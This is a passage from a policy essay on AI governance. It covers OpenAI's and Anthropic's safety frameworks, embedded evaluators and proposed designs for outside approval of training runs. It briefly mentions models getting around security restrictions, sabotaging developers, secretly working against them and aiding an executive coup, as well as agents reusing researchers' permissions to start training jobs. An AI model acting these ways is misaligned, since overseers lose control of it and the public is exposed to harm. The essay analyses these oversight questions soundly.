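In August 2026 Astra came close to that level in hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as a result. On 1 September, according to Axios, OpenAI classed Astra as its first critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later the company began releasing it. No rewritten framework seems to have appeared before the release or by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said the company was still "working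 on a framework to codify these practices". The April 2025 version therefore appears to remain in force.

OpenAI did not necessarily break its rules. Under the framework, the update was expected but not required, and development could continue once OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, which it may have done without revising the framework. OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. But there was no published standard for the critical level, so outsiders could not check the decision against one. The framework's strictest rule depended on a standard that OpenAI had yet to write, and OpenAI could decide when that standard was complete.

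### Reviews between stages

OpenAI described a more detailed procedure on 18 November, and the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) gives a full account. A model now passes through three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by employees for their ordinary work, and release to customers. Before each move, a safety review has to assess the model and the safeguards around it.

The review before employees use a model may be the most valuable addition. The 2025 framework covered internal use less completely. Once employees can use the model, it is no longer isolated and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal computer systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It tests for specific failures, such as a model getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the new model tends to behave.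 It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

The procedure still relies on people who work for OpenAI. The advisory group may check the decision at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

These reviews are also designed mainly for a model that misbehaves or a customer who misuses it. They would do less against an executive who wanted to use an unreleased model to gain power. OpenAI monitors all internal use of its frontier models that involves tools, so it might well detect such a plan. But the staff who read the alerts ultimately answer to the chief executive, who can also overrule the advisory group. Only the board can overrule him, and somebody would have to tell the board in time.

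### Anthropic's changing exceptions

Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency. A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, had to be developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and loosening the restrictions on Anthropic's own AI had to help stop the catastrophe. Anthropic promised to consult government authorities first and to make its reasons public as far as it could.

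The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, allowed an exception in a much less severe emergency. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned, as OpenAI later did, that its own extra risk would be small. It would admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult a government beforehand.

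Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went further. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. How much this exception changes depends on what counts as a significant lead. On Epoch AI's index, the typical leader has stayed in front for about seven weeks. If a significant lead meant several months, Anthropic would almost always be exempt from pausing.

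The usual defence of such a change is that a careful developer who stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. This is a serious argument if rivals would continue and the leading developer has some influence over how safely they work. But rivals can use the same argument, so two companies that would each prefer to pause may both keep going because each expects the other to. Critics took the new version as a sign that voluntary pauses were over. In April, after readers had found the new text unclear, Anthropic (2026) stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. This addresses the worry that the new policy ruled pauses out, but it does not restore the duty to pause, since a company can stop its own work without a policy that says so.

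Anthropic's policy had gone through eight versions by May 2026, four of them within about three months. Anthropic says it revises the policy because the science is young and it learns from applying the rules. In 2024, for example, it admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The lapse was minor and the reason may have been good, but Anthropic was acting as both regulator and regulated party when it doubled a deadline it had missed. In its favour, it publishes each change, usually with the altered wording marked, so critics can see what it has given up.

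A change Anthropic made in May 2025 matters more for split authority. The company had planned to require several people's approval for access to a model's weights at its third security level, which would have divided custody of them. Version 2.2 narrowed the threats that this level had to withstand by excluding all sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Divided custody should protect against capable insiders with privileged access, though a company may reasonably doubt that it can stop its most skilled employees.

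Even an unchanged threshold can leave a lot to the company's judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's fourth level of ability to carry out AI research. It also wrote that ruling this level out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic took the cautious option and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, as if the stricter rule already applied, but the policy left that decision to the company.

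### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has an unusual body outside its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Version 3.2 of the policy, effective 29 April 2026, gave the trust the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models the company has deployed, and to approve or refuse the reviewers Anthropic selects. The policy also requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly.

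The second power lets the trust veto a proposed reviewer, for example one it thought was too close to the company. But if the reviewer chosen concluded that a model was too dangerous, these provisions would not let the trust withdraw it. The review might also come late, because the reports cover models already in use.

The trust could still act through the directors it elects, who could replace a chief executive. This power is strong but very slow, so it would probably be more useful against a pattern of bad decisions than against a release planned for the following week. The regular briefings make it more credible, since trustees who already know the background need less time to decide whether to act.

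| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership appoints after consulting the board | Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership appoints | Anthropic's own staff, and outside reviewers of some Risk Reports |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive or a designated person | Anthropic |
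| Who can intervene | The board can reverse a decision | The board can reverse a decision | The trust can request an outside review and approve the reviewer, but version 3.2 gave it no power to reverse a decision |
| Emergency provision | Fast track when a risk grows quickly | The same | Freedom to pause at any time |
| Competitor provision | None | May lower safeguards on stated conditions | No duty to pause without a significant lead |

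### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

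The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. All four assess models and tests, and their access differs.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; conditions on publishing what employees tell them |
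| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to help find faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see a lot that outsiders normally cannot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they receive unreleased models, source code, training data and records from the monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports, which must include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects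 what readers can conclude.

Employees' statements are harder to publish. Apollo can use one only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. This protection is useful because readers would learn something from a series of refusals, but it is weaker than letting Apollo publish the statement, since readers would not learn its content.

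Several researchers thought that OpenAI had retreated from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees OpenAI has not pre-approved can approach Apollo's team, but the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", which an outsider limited to approved documents and people may never discover.

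OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools. An AI company has good reason to limit access to its secrets, because each additional person with copies of weights or source code could leak them, but this applies less strongly to conversations with staff.

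Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further, arguing that the terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why there were negotiations at all, given Altman's public promise. Mowshowitz says OpenAI dismissed the three, at least ostensibly, for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know from experience how such collaborations work. The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking frankly to assessors, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

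Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but noted that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Better access alone would not close this gap, because an assessor could find that a model behaves well without learning whether the leadership had bypassed the advisory group before releasing it. A follow-up by Transluce, which both sides hope to carry out in early 2027, would come closer to such a check because it would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

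These terms do not let the assessors stop a run or a release. OpenAI's assessors may judge, within limits, but the company needs nothing they control to proceed. This is almost the reverse of the position of the Atomic Energy Commission's custodians in 1956, who physically held the weapons but had no right to judge whether an emergency was justified. The assessors' influence depends on OpenAI listening to them or on readers caring about what they publish.

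### The White House accord and the law

OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and five other technology companies signed on 29 September. OpenAI said it had agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could ignore its auditor without breaking any law, though it might harm its reputation and its relations with the president.

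California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to train or release a model. They can face penalties for failing to follow what they publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the California law and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. That framework covers models that exceed legal thresholds of computing power. The company's main set of rules is still its separate Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on those thresholds.

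The wording of a company's exceptions has some legal importance. If a developer must by law follow its published framework, a broad competitor clause protects it from a charge of breaking that framework, because the clause allows it to relax its safeguards. A law that enforces companies' own promises may therefore encourage them to promise less.

Public authorities can sometimes act more forcefully after a company has gone ahead. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The European Commission does have the power to stop a model from outside the company, because the EU's AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall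 a general-purpose model on the European market. But the developer can release the model first, and a recall cannot retrieve published weights or end the model's use inside an American company.

Outsiders have several ways to examine a frontier developer and a few ways to halt or punish it, but they lack a second approver's power to withhold consent before a decision to start.

### Who delegates to whom

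This makes the AI case different from the nuclear one from the start. Eisenhower delegated part of his own authority to officers, so the presidency could take it back when Kennedy and Johnson wanted tighter control.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, whom a second approver would have to check, already makes the decisions. He did not get this power from an outside body that was too slow to use it. He appoints the group that advises him, for one-year terms, and may choose someone else to decide in his place. If he withdrew that delegation, the power would return to him. The board's role is closest to that of the president in nuclear predelegation, because it leaves ordinary decisions to the chief executive and can reverse them. This is a standing delegation, as in most companies, and does not depend on an emergency or a competitor.

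The closest parallel in the nuclear history is therefore the Atomic Energy Commission's loss of custody of nuclear weapons, though no outside body has held an equivalent power over OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Claims of urgency can hardly be used to remove a power that no outside body has, but they can be used to argue against creating it. A company could also ask for exceptions so broad that a new approver would seldom have anything to approve.

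Urgency does not explain every limit on outsiders either. OpenAI restricted its assessors' access to employees and internal messages for security and confidentiality, and did not claim that conversations with employees would slow down a training run.

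## How could authority stay divided when decisions are fast?

No outside body has to agree before OpenAI or Anthropic starts a training run. Dividing that decision would therefore require creating a second approver and preventing claims of urgency from being used to bypass it. Legislators have begun to consider a weaker power, which would let a government shut down dangerous AI in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes recommendations that California published on 18 November 2026 and an outline that three members of Congress released the next day, both of which include this power. Neither had become law, and the summaries don't specify what evidence would justify a shutdown.

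Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also called for legislation. Under his principles, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But a developer could go ahead if the regulator didn't object in time. If the rule required consent instead, the developer would have to wait for the regulator, which would give it more reason to look for a way around the rule.

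### One party to stop, two to start

The simplest design lets either party stop a run but requires both to start one. It suits decisions where a mistaken start could do far more harm than a mistaken stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a rocket launch, where every station answers and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor who could halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside an isolated environment.

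The fear of an AI-enabled coup is a reason to require approval for access to powerful models too. In the scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an unreleased model replaces the human conspirators. An approval rule would bring back a person who could refuse to help or tell others. The rule would have to cover copies of the weights and any use of a powerful model without its normal safeguards, and at least one approver would have to be independent of the chief executive. Anthropic once planned to require several employees to approve access to weights. Such a rule would stop a lone thief but not an executive who had appointed all the approvers.

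A second approver adds protection only if it makes its own assessment. If the developer's reviewers and the outside approver would each miss a dangerous flaw in one case out of five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in one case out of 25. If the outsider relies on the developer's report instead, the flaw will still get through in one case out of five. Requiring two approvals also blocks more harmless work. If each party wrongly refuses one harmless run in ten, again independently, about 19 per cent of harmless runs will fail to get both approvals.

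The power to stop needs limits too. If the developer could restart a run alone, a stop might last only minutes, so restarting should also require both parties. But then the approver could block a run indefinitely without persuading anyone, so a third body should hear any dispute within days. If a hospital or an air-defence unit depends on a model, one person acting alone might be allowed to restrict new uses but not to shut the model down.

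Employees often notice trouble before an approver does. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the "andon cord" on Toyota's production lines, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. Giving employees at an AI company a similar power would cause some false alarms. Their protection from punishment would also be hard to enforce, since a manager can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

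### Deputies for the second approver

An approver who is ill or on a long flight creates the same problem as a president nobody can reach. Eisenhower addressed it by letting commanders act without his approval. Succession would instead pass the decision to a named deputy, whose consent the developer would still need. Bureau of AI advises companies to name a decision-maker and a deputy for each level of AI incident, and an outside approver could name deputies in the same way.

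Suppose an approver and two deputies are each out of reach 5 per cent of the time. If their absences are unrelated, all three will be unreachable only about once in 8,000 attempts. That figure doesn't hold if they all depend on the same network, because one outage could cut off all three, just as one strike on Washington could have killed most of the president's successors. The deputies should therefore live in different places and have more than one means of communication.

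Deputies also have to know enough about the developer's work to judge a case at short notice, so they need regular briefings, which increase the number of people who could leak its secrets. A developer might wait until the most lenient deputy is on duty. To prevent this, a deputy should not be able to reverse the approver's refusal of the same request. The approver should regain authority over new requests upon returning, so that two people never hold it at once.

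### Who declares the emergency

Under the 1956 memorandum, military commanders could declare the emergency that put the weapons in military hands. The Roman Republic separated declaring an emergency from taking control in one. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator with emergency powers. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so consuls had good reason to resist the request unless the danger was real. A dictator could serve for six months at most, and some ninety kept to that limit over three centuries, though Sulla and Caesar later held the title without it.

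For AI, this would mean that a developer could present evidence of an emergency but somebody else would have to declare it. But under the competitor clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic, each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies relaxing its own rules. A public agency that tests models would be a better judge, but the defence ministry would not, because it might want to use the model itself.

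If people with nothing to gain from an emergency decide whether to declare one, they usually know less about the situation than those who would gain, and they need time to catch up. They may also declare an emergency too readily, since the public would blame them for ignoring a real danger but might never hear about a false alarm.

### Permissions that expire

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, feared that each new attack would leave behind permanent restrictions on liberty. In The American Prospect, he proposed a way to make emergency powers end. Acting alone, a president could declare an emergency for only a week or two, while Congress considered the matter. A majority of both houses could then continue it for two months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the following two 70 per cent, and every extension after that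 80 per cent.

At the last stage, just over a fifth of either house could end the emergency. A president who knows he will soon need his opponents' votes has reason to use the powers moderately from the start. The opponents need information to vote sensibly, so Ackerman wanted them to hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency. He also wanted the majority needed to declare another emergency to fall only gradually after one ended, so that a government could not let an emergency lapse and start again with a bare majority.

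South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. Parliament can approve an emergency by a simple majority for up to 21 days and then extend it once for up to three months, but further extensions need 60 per cent. This threshold doesn't restrain a government whose own party has enough seats to meet it. In 1999 the governing party won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, so it could have kept renewing an emergency without opposition votes.

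That matters for AI because an approval body would probably be small. On a panel of five, a bare majority and 60 per cent both mean three votes, while 70 and 80 per cent both mean four. If the developer had appointed four of the members, rising thresholds would achieve nothing. With a single approver there is no minority, so renewals would have to become harder in some other way, such as by requiring the consent of a further body each time.

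*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies expiry to AI more generally by proposing periodic reauthorisation, modelled on emergency state powers that lapse unless renewed. This works for things that continue, such as a training run or employees' access to a model, but has no effect once a developer has published the weights. Transition rules can also weaken it, as when they let surveillance under Section 702 continue after the law had lapsed.

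Ackerman's critics objected to planning for emergencies in this way. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, saw a fashion for "talk of leaving the Constitution behind". Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, opened with the preventive detentions after the 2001 attacks and argued that the proposal had a moral blind spot. Voting rules can limit how long a power lasts, but they can't make it right to grant the power. An AI scheme should probably keep some acts outside any emergency clause, such as giving one executive sole use of a model without safeguards.

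Ackerman recognised that officials might use a ready-made emergency procedure for middling crises, but he also saw a danger in overly rigid time limits. Poland's constitution limits an emergency to 90 days and one extension of 60. If the danger outlasts those limits, officials may break the law. A developer facing a real attack might do the same, so an expired permission should be renewable, but harder to renew each time.

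### Waiting periods and preapproved categories

A compulsory waiting period spares reviewers from having to decide quickly. Amodei proposes barring a much more capable model from helping to build its successors, except through safety work, for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days from the end of training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A typical leading model holds first place for less than 60 days, so a company that waited alone would risk losing its lead. A law binding every developer in the country would remove the risk from domestic rivals, but not from foreign ones.

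The exception for safety work requires someone to decide what qualifies. A better method of finding a model's mistakes can also produce a more capable model, and a developer in a hurry would have a strong incentive to call it safety research.

Any system of categories has this problem, but an overloaded approver needs categories. In the earlier example, one body received a case every two weeks on average and needed three weeks for each, so its backlog grew without limit. Suppose it now writes rules for routine cases. It still needs three weeks for a quarter of cases, but only 0.4 weeks, about two working days, to confirm that each of the others falls within the rules.

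The average review now takes 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 1.05 weeks. The body is busy 52.5 per cent of the time (ρ = 0.525), and the mean square of the review time is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 2.37. With half a case arriving each week, the queueing formula gives:

mean wait = (0.5 × 2.37) / (2 × 0.475) ≈ 1.25 weeks

A case that needs full review therefore takes a little over four weeks. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Diario TI, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic could have completed a full review within this delay, which it chose for itself.

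The categories have removed the backlog, but they are also a standing delegation for three-quarters of cases. The body decides in advance what is routine, then checks only whether each case fits a category. Control depends on where the body draws that boundary, and a small change in it has a large effect on the queue.

| Share of cases given full review | Time the body is busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
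| One in ten | 33% | 0.4 weeks |
| One in four | 52.5% | 1.25 weeks |
| One in three | 63% | 2.1 weeks |
| One in two | 85% | 7.6 weeks |

The developer therefore gets faster answers when more cases are called routine, and the approver gets a shorter queue. Neither can be relied on to limit what counts as routine, so a separate body should approve changes to the categories. It should also have its own staff review more than one in ten of the cases that passed as routine. If the approver itself gave one in ten a full review, the mean wait would rise to about two weeks, and at this volume it would still examine only about two such cases a year, too few to reveal much.

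### A ban on subdelegation

Eisenhower tried to stop his commanders from passing their authority down without his approval, but Ellsberg's account of the Pacific suggests he may have failed. A similar ban for AI would let the approver's staff examine a case and recommend a decision, but only the approver or a deputy could decide. It would also stop the approver from asking the developer to certify its own work. Rosenbacke and colleagues blame that practice for the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing carried out checks for its own regulator before two crashes killed 346 people.

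The ban would have to cover AI systems as well as people. A researcher with permission to run experiments might tell an AI agent to start new training jobs whenever earlier ones gave good results. The agent would then be using the researcher's permission, perhaps long after the researcher had moved to other work. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose, an expiry date and no more permissions than it needs. There would be a further problem if an approver let a model judge applications and the model came from the applicant.

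A strict ban on delegation creates a bottleneck, and a busy approver may sign whatever the staff have written. The staff would then hold the real authority, even though the ban was formally still in force. The ban is practical only if the approver has few decisions to make, so it depends on the categories to keep routine cases out of the approver's queue.

### Review after each use

People who neither requested nor declared the emergency should review every use of an emergency clause soon afterwards. The review should be prompt because information about a failure can take a long time to reach anyone who understands it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

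The reviewers should judge the decision on what people knew at the time, not how it turned out. Otherwise an approver might refuse every difficult case, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. A written record from before the decision, including any warning and the answer to it, would let the reviewers judge fairly. The review must also be able to change something, such as the rules, the categories or the developer's right to use the clause again.

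### When the second approver fails

Even a well-designed approver may do the job badly. It could refuse every run, since nobody can blame it for a disaster if the run never happens. It could also demand favours in return for consent. A government approver might press a company to accept military uses or drop a policy that officials disliked. Short deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit these abuses, but they would also create another body that somebody could capture.

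Supervisors are more likely to be captured when the developer pays them. The auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron, signed off on its misleading accounts and collapsed after Enron did. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all laboratories pay into a common fund run by an independent body, and that no laboratory be able to dismiss its own supervisor. This would remove the most direct pressure, but supervisors could still hope for well-paid jobs at the company or come to share the views of the people they meet there every day.

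An honest approver may still approve everything, because the developer's experts know more and each refusal leads to a dispute. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concern about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A low number of refusals doesn't prove that an approver is weak, since developers may have learned to submit only sound plans. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative. An independent tester could also submit an application with a deliberate flaw and see whether the approver finds it.

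They concede that rules shift discretion to the people who define and verify the triggers rather than removing it. The theories they draw on also do not prove that their measures would work. The evidence for each design comes mainly from banks, armies and legislatures, whose decisions differ from an AI laboratory's.

### A clause for an urgent training run

OpenAI wrote in its September guidelines that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The sample clause below would send that documentation to someone who could refuse to let the run continue. Its time limits are illustrative.

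1. The developer may not start a training run above the agreed size until the outside approver consents in writing. Silence counts as refusal.
2. The developer may ask for an urgent decision if delay would expose people outside the company to serious harm and if it could not have applied earlier. A public testing agency, which gains no access to the model from its decision, has two days to confirm the facts.
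3. If the agency confirms them, the approver has five days to examine the developer's safety case and decide, with written reasons.
4. If the approver does not acknowledge the request within 12 hours, full authority passes to the first deputy on a list that the developer did not choose, and after another 12 hours to the second. If nobody answers, the run does not start.
5. Consent covers one run for 14 days. An independent panel of five may renew it, by three votes the first time and four votes after that. Without renewal, the developer saves the model's current state and pauses the run.
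6. Nobody may pass on a power under this clause to another person, a company or an AI system.
7. The developer or the approver may stop the run at once, and both must agree to restart it. The panel must hear an appeal against a refusal or a stop within seven days, and may give consent in the approver's place.
8. The panel publishes a review within 30 days of each request. A developer that made a false claim knowingly or carelessly may not use this clause for a year.

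A developer might falsely claim that a careless rival is about to finish a far more capable model. Losing customers would not qualify as an emergency, so the developer must also show that the rival's lead would endanger the public and that its own run would reduce the danger. The agency can question the rival and any independent evaluators working there, and tell the developer only whether it has confirmed the claim. If the agency can't confirm the claim within two days, the request joins the ordinary queue and takes about a month. Had the claim been true, that month would have set the developer back a little over one point on Epoch AI's index at the recent rate of progress.

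The agency might also believe the false claim, just as an independent agency in 1958 might well have confirmed the missile gap. Under the clause, however, a successful false claim gets the developer a faster review of one run, and the approver can still refuse. The panel checks the facts again after two weeks. The main loss is that the review is less thorough, because it takes five days instead of three weeks. A developer that could repeatedly make plausible claims would therefore escape full scrutiny. The one-year ban is meant to prevent that, but it depends on whether the panel can tell carelessness from an honest mistake.

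If the approver is unreachable, the developer waits up to 24 hours before the last deputy takes over. If a network failure cuts off all three, the run stays on hold until someone answers. The Atlantic commander's instructions, by contrast, let him treat a complete loss of contact as evidence of an attack. Under the clause, losing contact never gives the developer any authority, so the developer gains nothing by making the approver hard to reach. The rule could still do harm if a long outage coincided with a real emergency, though defenders could use an existing model under a list agreed beforehand.

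The clause can't physically prevent a developer from starting a large run without approval. A technical lock could help, much as permissive action links did for nuclear weapons, by requiring a code from the approver or a deputy before the chips would begin the run. A developer that owned the chips and wrote the software could probably remove the lock. Bypassing it would be harder if another company owned the data centre and controlled the lock, but that company would need protection from pressure by the developer, which would be one of its largest customers.
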